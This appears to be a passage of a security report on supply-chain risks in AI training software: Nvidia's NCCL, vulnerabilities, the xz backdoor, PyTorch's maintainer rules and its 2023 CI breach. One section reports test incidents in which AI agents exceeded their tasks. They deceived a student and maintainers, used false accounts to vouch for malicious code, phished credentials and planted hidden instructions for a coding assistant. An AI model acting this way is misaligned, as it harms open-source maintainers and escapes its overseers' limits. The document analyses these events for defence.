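| CUTLASS | Supplies building blocks for matrix kernels | Yes | BSD for the main library | Yes, with CUDA |
| NVSHMEM | Lets a GPU read and write other GPUs' memory | Yes, since 2025 | — | Yes, with CUDA |
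| Transformer Engine | Runs model layers in low-precision arithmetic | Yes | Apache 2.0 | Yes, with CUDA and cuDNN |

Google's *The declaration-only header for NCCL*, a note about version 2.15.5, links to a BSD licence for NCCL. Like Apache 2.0, this licence lets anyone modify the code and pass it on. But Nvidia's *NCCL SLA*, a separate software licence agreement, limits evaluation copies to internal use. It is unclear how the two licences relate, so a company that wants to redistribute Nvidia's prebuilt files should check the terms that come with them.

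Compiling a library from source doesn't remove the dependence on Nvidia. Nvidia's *NCCL* gives short commands for this, but they require CUDA to be installed. The code therefore goes through Nvidia's closed compiler, and a compromised compiler could add harmful code to a library whose source was clean.

### How NCCL adds up gradients

NCCL's basic method is the ring all-reduce. Suppose *N* chips each hold a gradient and all need the sum. NCCL treats the chips as a ring and divides each gradient into *N* equal pieces. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) describes two phases, one that adds the pieces and one that distributes the sums.

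In the adding phase, each chip sends one piece to its neighbour. The neighbour adds its own version of that piece and sends the running total onwards at the next step. After *N* − 1 steps, each chip has the complete sum for one piece. The completed pieces then travel round the ring for another *N* − 1 steps, and each chip copies them as they pass. Over both phases a chip sends 2(*N* − 1) pieces of size *D*/*N*, so the total it sends is

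$$V = \frac{2(N-1)}{N}\,D$$

With 8 chips and 1 GB of gradients, each piece is 0.125 GB and each chip sends 14 of them, or 1.75 GB. The amount each chip sends stays below 2 GB however many chips are added. If the chips sent everything to a single chip instead, that chip would receive 7 GB and then send 7 GB back.

The number of steps does keep growing, though. If each step has a fixed delay α and each gigabyte takes β seconds to send, the whole operation takes roughly

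$$T = 2(N-1)\,\alpha + \frac{2(N-1)}{N}\,D\,\beta$$

A single ring of 100,000 chips would need 199,998 steps. With an illustrative delay of five microseconds per step, the delays alone would total about a second, not counting the time to move data. NCCL can also arrange chips as a tree, which needs far fewer steps. *Synthesizing Optimal Collective Algorithms* (2020) identified the methods NCCL used from its source code, which nobody outside Nvidia could do for cuBLAS.

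If one chip introduces an error into a running total during the adding phase, the error stays in the finished total, which every chip then copies. Every copy of the model makes the same wrong update, so comparing the copies does not reveal the error. An error in the distribution phase is easier to find because it affects only the chips further along the ring, whose copies of the model no longer match the rest.

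Methods that divide the weights among the chips, such as PyTorch's FSDP, run the two phases separately. Each chip uses its completed piece of the gradient to update its own share of the weights, and the chips exchange the weights afterwards. A weight may then have no second copy to compare it with.

A developer can partly check NCCL's sum of the gradients without rerunning it. Each chip totals the numbers in its own gradient, and a separate program adds those totals. The result should match the total of the numbers in the combined gradient, apart from rounding. This check would catch a faulty chip that produced one large error, but it would miss errors smaller than the rounding. Someone who altered NCCL on purpose could also evade it by making two errors cancel.

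NCCL is also a good place to hide code that steals data. It runs inside the training program and normally reads GPU memory and opens network connections between machines, so unusual traffic from it would stand out less than traffic from a matrix library.

### Who can change NCCL

Anyone can read, modify and compile NCCL, but Nvidia decides what goes into the official version. The repository belongs to Nvidia's GitHub account, and its front page doesn't list who may merge changes. Nvidia also offers separate downloads there of what it calls the official and tested builds. For much of the library's history, Nvidia published each version on GitHub as one large commit, so readers could compare two versions but couldn't see the work in between or what Nvidia's reviewers had said about it.

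Nvidia updates NCCL often. The notes from Nvidia (2026) cover four versions from 2.29.2 to 2.30.3, the newest as of April. Each release can add substantial new code. Nvidia's *NCCL v2.29.7 Release* describes new functions for GPU programs, a way to release and restore memory during a run, and support for switching to another network port after a failure.

Outsiders can propose changes to NCCL, though it isn't clear how many Nvidia accepts. In a May 2024 copy of Nvidia's *Pull requests*, a change affecting jobs on large numbers of machines had been open since December 2023. This is weak evidence because the list leaves out accepted requests, and practice may have changed since. According to old contributor instructions for CUB, another Nvidia library, its team would integrate approved changes itself because it had to coordinate them with an internal repository. NCCL's team may have worked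 similarly.

A 2024 copy of ROCm's *Pull requests* for RCCL, AMD's counterpart to NCCL, includes unfinished drafts and labels that control which automated tests run, so outsiders could see at least some of AMD's everyday development before its release.

Cloud companies can change parts of NCCL's behaviour without Nvidia's approval because the library loads plugins. Google Cloud offers a package of plugins for its network, and customers who choose it must install NCCL itself from Nvidia's repositories. Microsoft went further and modified the library to create *MSCCL-EXECUTOR-NCCL*, which has its own repository and tests.

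### What users can check in closed libraries

Engineers can test cuBLAS without its source code by multiplying the same matrices with an independent program and comparing the results. But cuBLAS contains many kernels, and a test covers only the ones it triggers. If someone altered a kernel to give wrong answers only for rare inputs, ordinary tests would probably miss the change.

Another option is to turn the machine code back into readable instructions. Nvidia's licence bans reverse engineering, and even with permission a thorough audit would be an enormous job, because cuBLAS takes up hundreds of megabytes. Nvidia's inspection tools, nvdisasm and cuobjdump, are also closed-source and have had flaws. *Security Bulletin* (2025), a copy of an Nvidia notice from that September, lists 11 vulnerabilities in the CUDA toolkit, including one that lets a user crash cuobjdump. Cybersecurity Help's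 *SB2025092950* (2025) describes another, in which a specially made file can crash nvdisasm. Crashes are a minor harm, but an auditor shouldn't assume that these tools will handle a suspicious file safely.

A valid signature on a file shows that the signer had Nvidia's key and that nobody has changed the file since. It doesn't show what the code does, and neither does a checksum. Red Hat's *RHEA-2026:3640* gives checksums for NCCL 2.29.7 packages, so a customer can confirm that a download is the file Red Hat published.

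Signing keys can also leak. According to Kenh14's *Nhóm hacker tống tiền The Gentlemen gọi tên Nvidia* (2026), the hacking group Lapsus$ stole employee credentials and some proprietary source code from Nvidia in February 2022. Criminals soon signed malware with stolen Nvidia certificates, making the malware look like Nvidia's own software.

Another group, The Gentlemen, claimed in November 2026 to have Nvidia data and threatened to publish it on the 28th. *Hackerii amenință Nvidia că vor publica date confidențiale* (2026) reports that the group had shown no documents to support the claim and that Nvidia had found no sign of an intrusion into its own systems. Nvidia was investigating whether the attackers had broken into a business partner's systems instead.

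### Vulnerabilities in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's security bulletins list reported flaws and the versions that fix them. In October 2025 Nvidia began publishing some bulletins in machine-readable form, so a developer can automatically compare them with the software on its cluster. Outsiders find many of the flaws. Nvidia credits researchers from Xiaomi and Ant Group, among others, with finding flaws that have 2026 identification numbers.

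By mid-November 2026, stack.watch, a tracker that uses the US National Vulnerability Database, had counted 418 Nvidia vulnerabilities for the year, compared with 174 in 2025 and 34 in 2024. This doesn't necessarily mean Nvidia's code has got worse, because the company has more products than it did and more people may be looking for flaws in them. For example, eight of the nine entries dated 3 November concern Slurm, the job scheduler whose developer Nvidia bought in December 2025.

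The tracker has no product entry for NCCL or cuDNN. That is only mildly reassuring, because it can list a flaw in one product under another's name. Flaws in nvJPEG, an image library, appear under the CUDA toolkit. A kernel that returned a wrong sum might not count as a vulnerability, and if Nvidia found the mistake, it could fix it as an ordinary bug without issuing a security bulletin.

The most serious flaw for a training cluster was probably CVE-2026-24187 in the GPU driver, which Nvidia disclosed in May 2026. It is a use-after-free error: the driver keeps using memory after releasing it, and by then an attacker may be able to control what that memory contains. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* gives it a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and lists running code, stealing data and gaining higher privileges among the possible results. CISA, the US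 cybersecurity agency, marked exploitation as "none" on 26 May in an assessment included in the GCVE record.

An attacker needs local access to exploit CVE-2026-24187, a flaw in Nvidia's GPU display driver. In a forum post titled *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a supplier asked Nvidia whether a financial customer had to install the fix on servers with no outside connection. Isolation keeps out remote attackers, but if an engineer installs a compromised Python package on those servers, its code runs locally, and a driver flaw could give it control of the whole machine. Operators of isolated clusters therefore still have a good reason to patch.

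In November 2026 Nvidia disclosed a flaw in Transformer Engine, CVE-2026-65106, that can let an attacker run code when a user loads an untrusted file. It disclosed similar flaws in how Megatron-LM loads datasets and checkpoints, the saved copies of a model. A frontier developer mostly loads files it made itself, which lowers the risk. But an intruder who could write to the developer's storage might replace a checkpoint and use it to get into the training cluster.

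The other flaws in the table are less likely to affect the model. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Merlin) Products January 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) covers one in a Windows developer tool that ships with CUDA, and Tenable's *NVIDIA CUDA Toolkit < 13.1 Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026) listed no known exploit for that month's CUDA flaws.

A flaw in DCGM Exporter, Nvidia's GPU monitoring tool, let anyone who could reach the tool crash it without logging in. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that researchers at the security company Lava found over 2,000 GPU servers, belonging to about 300 organisations, with the tool open to the internet. Nvidia fixed the flaw, but only the operators could block public access to their servers.

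The driver versions below come from GCVE and ASCII.jp's *NVIDIAのGPUドライバーに脆弱性 最新版へアップデートを*, and they apply to Nvidia's Tesla data-centre cards on Linux.

| Software | Disclosed | Main danger | Severity | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA toolkit, inspection tools | September 2025 | Tool crashes | — | — |
| CUDA toolkit, Windows developer tool (CVE-2025-33229) | January 2026 | Attacker runs code | 7.3 | Before 13.1 |
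| GPU driver (CVE-2026-24187) | May 2026 | Local user takes over the machine | 8.8 | Before 595.71.05, 580.159.03 or 535.309.01, depending on the branch |
| Slurm (CVE-2026-65108) | September 2026 | Memory error in a process with full system rights | — | Before 26.05.4, 25.11.8 or 25.05.9, depending on the branch |
| DCGM Exporter (CVE-2026-47483) | October 2026 | Remote attacker crashes monitoring | 8.2 | — |
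| Transformer Engine (CVE-2026-65106) | November 2026 | Untrusted file runs code | — | — |

### Replacing Nvidia's libraries

DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own open-source matrix library but still depends on Nvidia's compiler. Projects that replace NCCL similarly still depend on other Nvidia software, unless the developer also switches to non-Nvidia chips.

A developer that moves to AMD chips can use RCCL. According to *Synthesizing Optimal Collective Algorithms*, RCCL was, as of 2020, a port of Nvidia's NCCL that used the same core algorithms and differed only in how it dealt with the hardware. A flaw in the shared design could therefore affect both libraries. AMD compiles RCCL with its own tools, so a compromised Nvidia compiler would not affect it.

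Meta built NCCLX, an extended version of NCCL, for very large clusters. Meta's engineers can change it without asking Nvidia, but *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) thanks Nvidia's NCCL team for "insightful discussions and technical support". Few people know the code as well as that team, so the help is sensible, but it also means that NCCLX is not an independent check on NCCL. A newer PyTorch interface for communication between chips, torchcomms, makes it easier to switch among NCCL, NCCLX and RCCL, but it still relies on one of them to carry out the communication.

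Meta has a more independent library for its own chips. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) describes the library, which Meta designed together with MTIA 300, its first chip with networking built into the package. The host computer prepares a full description of each operation in advance, including the dependencies between steps. Separate engines on the chip then carry it out while the main processors continue with other arithmetic. A run on these chips doesn't need NCCL or Nvidia's driver, and Meta controls both the chip design and the library.

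Google is in a similar position with TPUs, so other companies that train on them depend on Google instead of Nvidia. They can read XLA's public source, but Google supplies the TPU-specific compiler and runtime as a compiled file. Amazon does much the same with its Neuron software for Trainium chips. Anthropic uses Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so a flaw in one vendor's library need not affect everything it runs, but its engineers must track security problems from all three vendors.

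### Slurm and Hugging Face

Nvidia's influence now extends to software that also runs on other companies' chips. In December 2025, Nvidia announced that it had bought SchedMD, the main developer of the job scheduler Slurm. Digital Watch's *Open-source scheduler Slurm moves under NVIDIA ownership* reports that more than half of the world's top 100 supercomputers use Slurm. Slurm starts training jobs but takes no part in their calculations, and one of its processes can run with full administrative rights on a machine. A laboratory that trains on AMD chips and schedules its jobs with Slurm therefore depends on Nvidia too.

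Nvidia has promised to keep Slurm open-source and neutral between vendors. Slurm uses the GPL, as The Stack's *NVIDIA schlurps Slurm, snaffles SchedMD* notes, and this licence partly backs up the promise, because anyone can fork Slurm and anyone who distributes a modified version must provide its source. But it doesn't require Nvidia to fix problems on AMD clusters as quickly as on Nvidia clusters. Tim Wickberg, who announces Slurm's releases, was signing his messages as an Nvidia director by February 2026, when he warned users about a flaw in a program that Slurm uses for authentication (Wickberg, 2026, *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*).

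SchedMD also tells paying customers about security problems early. SchedMD (2026) released fixes for a group of Slurm flaws on 2 September and noted that it had told support customers about them on 19 August, two weeks before everyone else. One of the flaws could let an attacker read authentication keys from memory. Advance warning is common in the software industry and helps large sites prepare, but it also means Nvidia knows about unfixed flaws in its competitors' clusters before most of their operators do.

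Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, is much bigger but matters less for frontier training. Nvidia confirmed the $12.93 billion price on 3 September 2026. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date, though regulators could still block the deal. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times revenue, which suggests Nvidia wants the company mainly for its position among developers.

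Hugging Face hosts over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to Nvidia figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*. A frontier laboratory that trains a model from scratch may download some of those datasets, but it doesn't need Hugging Face to run a training step. Smaller developers who start from someone else's open model depend on the site much more.

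Nvidia says that users will remain free to choose other companies' chips and clouds. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI". If the deal closes, Nvidia will own Hugging Face, the main site where its competitors' customers look for open models, and only its own promise will require it to treat those competitors equally.

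## Could a false contributor become a trusted maintainer?

Google and Nvidia mostly choose the maintainers of their projects by hiring them. PyTorch and most small Python packages instead give merge rights to people who have done good work, which an attacker can also do. The best-documented example is xz Utils, a compression program whose library, liblzma, comes with most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining control of the project and then published a version with a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's machines.

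### How Jia Tan took over xz Utils

Lasse Collin had maintained xz as an unpaid hobby since designing its file format in the 2000s. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Tan's first patch, which added a small settings file for text editors, to 29 October 2021. Tan sent more patches, all apparently harmless even in hindsight, and Collin had merged four by April 2022.

That month someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that another of Tan's patches was still waiting. Someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow, and explained in June that long-term health problems had limited what he could do. The two kept pushing, with Kumar writing that nothing would progress without a new maintainer and Ens suggesting that Collin give away one of the two versions. Many of the email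 addresses in this campaign have not been found anywhere else online, even in leaked data, so they were probably fakes. According to Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, the identities Tan, Kumar and Ens all pressed Collin for a handover.

By the end of June 2022, Collin was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer. Tan was merging changes directly by 30 December, 14 months after Tan's first patch, and published a release in March 2023. The Intercept (2024) reports that a co-maintainer of xz could add code without anyone's approval.

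Tan then spent about a year on preparations that each had an innocent explanation. In March 2023 Tan arranged to receive the xz reports from Google's automated bug-finding service. In June an account called Hans Jansen contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later used to take effect. In July Tan set Google's tests to run without the feature that the improvement relied on. In January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to a service that Tan controlled.

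On 23 February 2024 Tan hid code in the repository inside binary files that looked like test data. The next day Tan released version 5.6.0. Its download package contained a script missing from the public source, and this script put the backdoor into the finished library. The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions had modified it to load a second library that does. On those systems, the attacker could run commands without logging in.

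Tan still needed the distributions to adopt the new version, and emailed a Fedora developer within days. Jansen returned to ask Debian to update, backed by more accounts with no other trace online. Meanwhile, a memory-checking tool had started reporting errors in liblzma. Tan committed a misleading fix, quietly repaired the backdoor, and released version 5.6.1.

Andres Freund, a database developer, found the backdoor because logins on his test machines were using too much processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reported that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it. He published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0. By then, distributions had adopted that release mostly in their pre-release versions.

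### What the attack needed

The table compares the conditions that helped Tan with those in PyTorch and in a typical small Python package. The last column is a generalisation, and some small packages are much better protected than it suggests.

| Condition | xz Utils | PyTorch | Small Python package |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person can hand over control | Yes | No, at least for Build + CI | Often |
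| Maintainers have never met the newcomer | Yes | Sometimes; many maintainers are paid colleagues | Usually |
| A maintainer can merge code alone | Yes | Not normally, but a second false account gets round this | Often |
| The code reaches a valuable target | Through OpenSSH | Directly | Through PyTorch and other packages |
| Warnings go to the attacker | Partly | Unlikely, with many maintainers | Possible |

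Tan also relied on files that reviewers couldn't easily read. The machine-learning libraries in a training stack often include such files too, such as saved models and arrays used for tests.

Malicious code in a training library might be less likely to be discovered by luck. An extra half-second is obvious in a login that normally takes a third of a second, but few people would notice it in a training program that takes minutes to start. A delay in the training step itself would be easier to notice. If a step normally takes ten seconds, another half-second makes a large run 5% slower, and developers watch training speed closely because they pay for every chip. An attacker would therefore do better to put slow code in the start-up phase.

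### PyTorch's admission rule

Build + CI is the most useful PyTorch module for an attacker to join, because everything the project releases passes through its systems. PyTorch published the rule for admitting maintainers in May 2026. A candidate needs at least six commits to the relevant part of the repository, including one in the past six months. Someone then opens a pull request that adds the candidate to the list of maintainers and to the merge rules. The pull request must stay open for at least two business days. The candidate joins only if no current maintainer objects and votes in favor outnumber votes against by at least three.

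The six-commit requirement is easy to meet. Tan had four patches merged within six months at a project whose only maintainer was struggling to keep up, whereas PyTorch merges about fifty commits a day. Someone who fixed small problems in PyTorch's test system could probably qualify in a few weeks. The rule has no minimum period of service and doesn't require candidates to prove their identity or name an employer.

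The votes are a much better defence. Kumar and Ens only had to wear down one person, whereas a false candidate for Build + CI has to win over three of its five maintainers without worrying either of the others enough to object. Outside accounts can't vote, however many impatient comments they post. If each maintainer had a 20% chance (an invented figure) of becoming suspicious enough to object, a sole maintainer would stop the candidate 20% of the time, and five who judged independently would do so 67% of the time. But real maintainers don't judge independently, and they may simply trust a respected colleague who proposes someone.

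Two business days is also short. A maintainer could return from a week's holiday to find that a new colleague has merge rights, and an attacker can choose when to apply.

The rule makes an exception for modules with fewer than three maintainers, where all of them must vote in favour. This exception doesn't apply to Build + CI today. But if PyTorch applied the same rule to linear algebra, which has one active maintainer, a newcomer would have to persuade only that person, as Tan did. The rule may not cover linear algebra, since the core maintainers approved some earlier appointments at a meeting.

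Already knowing a candidate gives maintainers protection that the written rule doesn't. At least two of the five Build + CI maintainers, Nikita Shulga and Alban Desmaison, are probably Meta employees. If they nominate someone from their own team, they have worked with that person, and Meta has verified the person's identity. A candidate who had no known employer and avoided video calls would stand out. This would probably stop a hurried attacker with an invented name.

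A patient false contributor would be harder to stop. PyTorch wants contributors from outside Meta, so maintainers can't refuse people just for being strangers. Someone could spend a year fixing broken tests, answering questions politely, and attending meetings. An intelligence agency could even use a real person with a real name and a suitable job. The current maintainers would then be judging a record of good work, which wouldn't show what the person intended to do later.

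Once admitted, the attacker would have less freedom than Tan had, because a maintainer's own changes normally need one other person's approval. But the attacker could submit the harmful change from a second account and approve it from the first. The second account would need no standing in the project, and whoever was behind Tan was probably running several identities. To stop this, PyTorch would have to require two maintainers to approve changes to its build system, so that the attacker would also need a second false maintainer or a careless honest one.

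### PyTorch's small dependencies

A patient attacker may not need to join the PyTorch project, because PyTorch, like OpenSSH on Debian, loads other people's code. PyTorch releases from 2025 required six small Python packages on every platform. They also required a packaging tool on newer versions of Python and the larger Nvidia and Triton packages on Linux.

| Package | What PyTorch uses it for |
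|---|---|
| filelock | Stops two processes from writing to the same cached file |
| typing-extensions | Makes newer type annotations work on older versions of Python |
| SymPy | Works with array sizes that the compiler doesn't know in advance |
| NetworkX | Helps choose which intermediate results to keep for the backward pass |
| Jinja2 | Fills in templates for some of the kernels that TorchInductor generates |
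| fsspec | Reads and writes saved models on remote storage |

None of the six packages has a confirmed count of active maintainers, which is a serious gap because that number would show how closely each resembles xz. PyPI lists the accounts that own or maintain a package, but an account may belong to somebody who stopped contributing years ago. A useful count would cover the people who reviewed changes in the past year and, separately, those who can upload a release. It should also cover the packages these six depend on, such as mpmath (required by SymPy) and MarkupSafe (required by Jinja2), because anyone who installs PyTorch gets those too.

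Hostile code in any of these packages would have the training program's permissions, even though most of them don't look related to machine learning and a security team might reasonably audit other software first. Jinja2 deserves particular attention because its output becomes part of kernel source code. Someone who controlled it could, in principle, change a training run's arithmetic without modifying PyTorch or Triton.

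A harmful release of one of these packages could also spread faster than the xz backdoor did. Tan had to persuade Linux distributions to take the new xz, and their slow testing gave Freund time to find the problem. PyPI has no comparable stage between a maintainer's upload and a user's installation. PyTorch requires an exact version of Triton, and PyTorch 2.5 and 2.6 also required an exact version of SymPy, but for the other five packages it has set at most a minimum version. Unless a developer has pinned those five, pip normally installs the newest release that fits.

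Frontier developers that pin every package and wait before upgrading have some of the same protection. A developer that waited two months before adopting any release would have avoided xz 5.6.0, but only because Freund exposed it 34 days after its release.

### Stolen accounts and hired maintainers

An attacker who steals a maintainer's account gets the same rights without two years of work, but the theft is easier to notice because the real owner may see an unfamiliar commit or a login email. An inactive maintainer's account is therefore attractive if the project never removed its permissions, because the owner might not look at the project for months and nobody would be surprised by a long silence.

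GitHub and PyPI both require two-factor authentication from people who publish code, so a stolen password is no longer enough to log in. But malware on a maintainer's computer may be able to use a session that is already logged in. Small projects are again more vulnerable, because a sole maintainer whose account has been stolen has no colleague to notice a strange change. At a project with five active reviewers, another maintainer might question the change within hours.

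A hostile party could also recruit someone who already has maintainer rights. PyTorch's maintainers keep their positions when they change employers, so nobody reviews their rights at that point, even if the new employer is a front. The recruit may not know who they work for until the first improper request, and by then they may depend on the salary. An unpaid maintainer of a small package could find even an honest offer of money hard to turn down.

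An attacker who tries to recruit a maintainer has to trust a real person, who can refuse, talk to the police, or go to prison, whereas a false identity like Tan could disappear. Recruitment therefore seems less likely than a false identity, though a government could apply pressure that a criminal group couldn't.

At company-run projects such as XLA, the attacker would need to get one of their own people hired. Background checks make this harder, but remote hiring has weakened them. US prosecutors have brought several cases over North Korean workers who got technology jobs at American companies under stolen or borrowed identities. Someone hired this way would start with the trust that Tan took more than a year to earn.

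### An AI agent with false accounts

In July 2026 an AI agent, without being asked, tried a hurried version of the xz campaign on a real maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given several models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

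In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a small open-source network scanner called myNetwork. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent had wrongly concluded that infecting the project would give it control of a machine in the challenge. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the code and posted a warning. The agent altered its submission to look harmless, argued with him, and urged the maintainer to merge it. It then used a second account to claim that it had reviewed the code independently and found it useful.

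Demir began to doubt himself, but he ran the code in an isolated environment and, with Claude's help, confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change. Demir had found the project while looking for open-source work to put on his CV, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, and had assumed he was arguing with a person. If he had picked another project that week, the maintainer would have had to spot the problem without his warning.

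The agent also tried other ways to get the same rights. It sent the maintainer and another developer deceptive emails, some with malicious downloads, to try to get their GitHub credentials and merge the change itself. On another of the maintainer's projects, it posted a message containing hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant. If a maintainer lets such an assistant read incoming messages and act on them, an attacker may be able to deceive the assistant without having to convince the maintainer.

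AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Some agents had also received the wrong instructions, which made the task look impossible by legitimate means, although the same behaviour occurred in runs where the agent had what it needed. AISI couldn't establish how far Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. The answer is important for judging the model but matters much less to a maintainer, who would receive the same messages either way.

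AISI then ran simulated tests of OpenAI's models, in which no message could reach a real project. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and, like the agent at myNetwork, used false accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The filters were again turned off for these tests, and Astra may have behaved differently because it saw signs of a simulation.

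OpenAI's system card for Astra contains results from a different set of AISI tests. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model pursued such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet. When the instructions forbade internet use, the number fell to 2 of 500. In some runs, Astra first submitted legitimate contributions to build trust, as Tan did.

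Clear instructions may therefore prevent most accidental attacks, but a criminal would give the opposite instructions. These percentages don't measure how often a deliberate campaign would succeed against people. In the system-card tests, other AI models simulated the response to everything Astra did, and a simulated developer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one. The only human maintainer known to have faced the full set of tactics refused the code.

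### What a campaign might cost

Tan's campaign needed skilled programming and several consistent personalities for more than two years. The cost of paying human engineers to do that work probably limited such attacks to governments and a few rich criminal groups. The myNetwork attempt took 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

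A later AISI test gives a rough price for this sort of work, although the task was to break into a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both cost between $10 and $11 an hour.

The first backdoored release came 848 days after Tan's first patch. An agent working one hour a day over that period would cost about $9,000 at those rates. One hour a day is a guess, and the total excludes the cost of people to supervise the agent and set up its accounts. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, many more attackers could afford it than could afford two years' salary for a good engineer.

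The price matters less for one campaign than for many at once. Suppose that an attacker starts 100 campaigns against small packages and each has an independent 1% chance of success, another invented figure. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%$$

and the agents would cost about $900,000 in total. The real chance would be lower if the false accounts resembled one another, because a maintainer who exposed one could help GitHub find the rest.

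Filters on commercial models may not block much of such a campaign, because writing good patches and answering users' questions is ordinary work that any coding assistant will do. The plainly harmful part comes only at the end, and the attacker could write it by hand or use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

AI can't shorten a waiting period as easily. If a maintainer waits a year before sharing release rights, an agent has to wait a year too. The agent at myNetwork asked for a merge almost immediately, from accounts with no history, which probably made it easier to doubt. PyTorch could add a minimum period of service to its Build + CI rule with almost no effort. An attacker would then have to keep each false identity convincing for longer, and other people would have more time to notice a mistake, though the rule would not stop another Jia Tan.

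Cheap agents also mean that a maintainer can infer less from a discussion. When two users complained about slow progress on xz, Collin could reasonably think that two people cared about it. A maintainer today has much less reason to think so, and the same doubt applies to praise for a contributor and to reviews from unfamiliar accounts. The safest response is to ignore how many strangers support a change and judge the code itself. That takes time, which Collin had run out of, though Demir's use of Claude suggests that AI can make this checking faster.

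## How have attackers got in through build and test systems?

An attacker who controls a project's build and test system can often publish packages under the project's name without winning anyone's trust. Continuous integration (CI) runs code from strangers, because testing a proposed change means running it. The same system often builds and uploads the finished package, so it holds the publishing keys. If a stranger's code can reach those keys, the stranger can publish without any maintainer's approval.

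PyTorch uses GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service. A project writes a workflow, a file that lists commands and the events that start them, such as a new pull request. A machine called a runner carries out the commands. While doing so, it may hold tokens, which act as passwords for GitHub or other services. GitHub supplies standard runners, but a project can connect its own, called self-hosted runners. By default, nothing wipes a self-hosted runner between jobs. GitHub advises public projects not to use self-hosted runners, but PyTorch has a good reason to use them, since it needs machines with AMD GPUs to test its code for those GPUs.

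### PyTorch in 2023

In 2023 two security researchers, Adnan Khan and John Stawinski, broke into PyTorch's CI to show that criminals could do the same. They first corrected a typo in a documentation file, and PyTorch accepted the fix, which made them contributors. GitHub's default setting required manual approval only for newcomers, so their later pull requests could start workflows without it (Willison, 2024).

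The researchers then opened a draft pull request, which didn't notify the maintainers, and used it to run their own program on three self-hosted runners. The program stayed there after the job finished. When an ordinary PyTorch job with more permissions ran on one of those machines, they copied its temporary token.

They used that token to delete the logs of their own jobs and to add Stawinski's name to the title of the PyTorch 2.0.1 release on GitHub, as harmless proof that they could edit releases. They then got their code into another workflow and took the long-lived tokens of two PyTorch bots, which gave them access to more than 93 of the project's repositories and administrative rights over several. A similar attack gave them keys to PyTorch's Amazon cloud storage, and they confirmed that they could write to the area that held its releases.

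The researchers stopped before uploading any malicious files or adding code to PyTorch's main branch, though they believed they could have. They could have used one stolen bot account to propose a change and the other to approve it, and PyTorch's merge bot could then have merged it. Earlier pull requests suggested that this would work, but nobody tested it. The researchers didn't know which users or systems took releases from the Amazon storage. Because PyTorch's releases used to go there before PyPI, a replaced file might also have reached ordinary users.

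PyTorch had more than 70 workflows and typically ran over ten of them an hour, so a few unusual jobs were easy to miss. The researchers reported the problem on 9 August 2023 through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, even though PyTorch had moved to its own foundation eleven months earlier. Meta passed the report to a product team the next day, had no update in September, and declared the problem mitigated on 16 October, but the researchers disagreed. In December Meta paid them $5,000, plus 10% for the delay, and described its fixes in more detail.

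Earlier that year, Meta had paid another researcher, Marcus Young, $10,000 for running code on a single PyTorch runner. Stawinski argued that PyTorch should have locked down its runners then. His argument is reasonable, because Young had already shown that an outsider could get onto one of these machines, and the later attack depended on doing the same.

PyTorch at first added other controls instead of requiring approval for every outsider, and the researchers had not examined those controls closely enough to judge them. By 2025, its published security policy required approval before tests ran on pull requests from people outside the project. Under that policy, some test runners were still reused between jobs, so PyTorch avoided giving them valuable keys. Release builds ran on new cloud machines that PyTorch discarded afterwards, and publishing required a manual step with credentials that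 PyTorch kept off GitHub.

Those rules would have blocked the 2023 attack at several points. The contributor who complained in July 2026 that nobody had approved his tests for a week may have run into the stricter rule, but the old default could also have made a newcomer wait, so his complaint doesn't show which setting PyTorch now uses. A better check would be whether someone with one merged typo fix still needs approval.

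### Ultralytics in 2024

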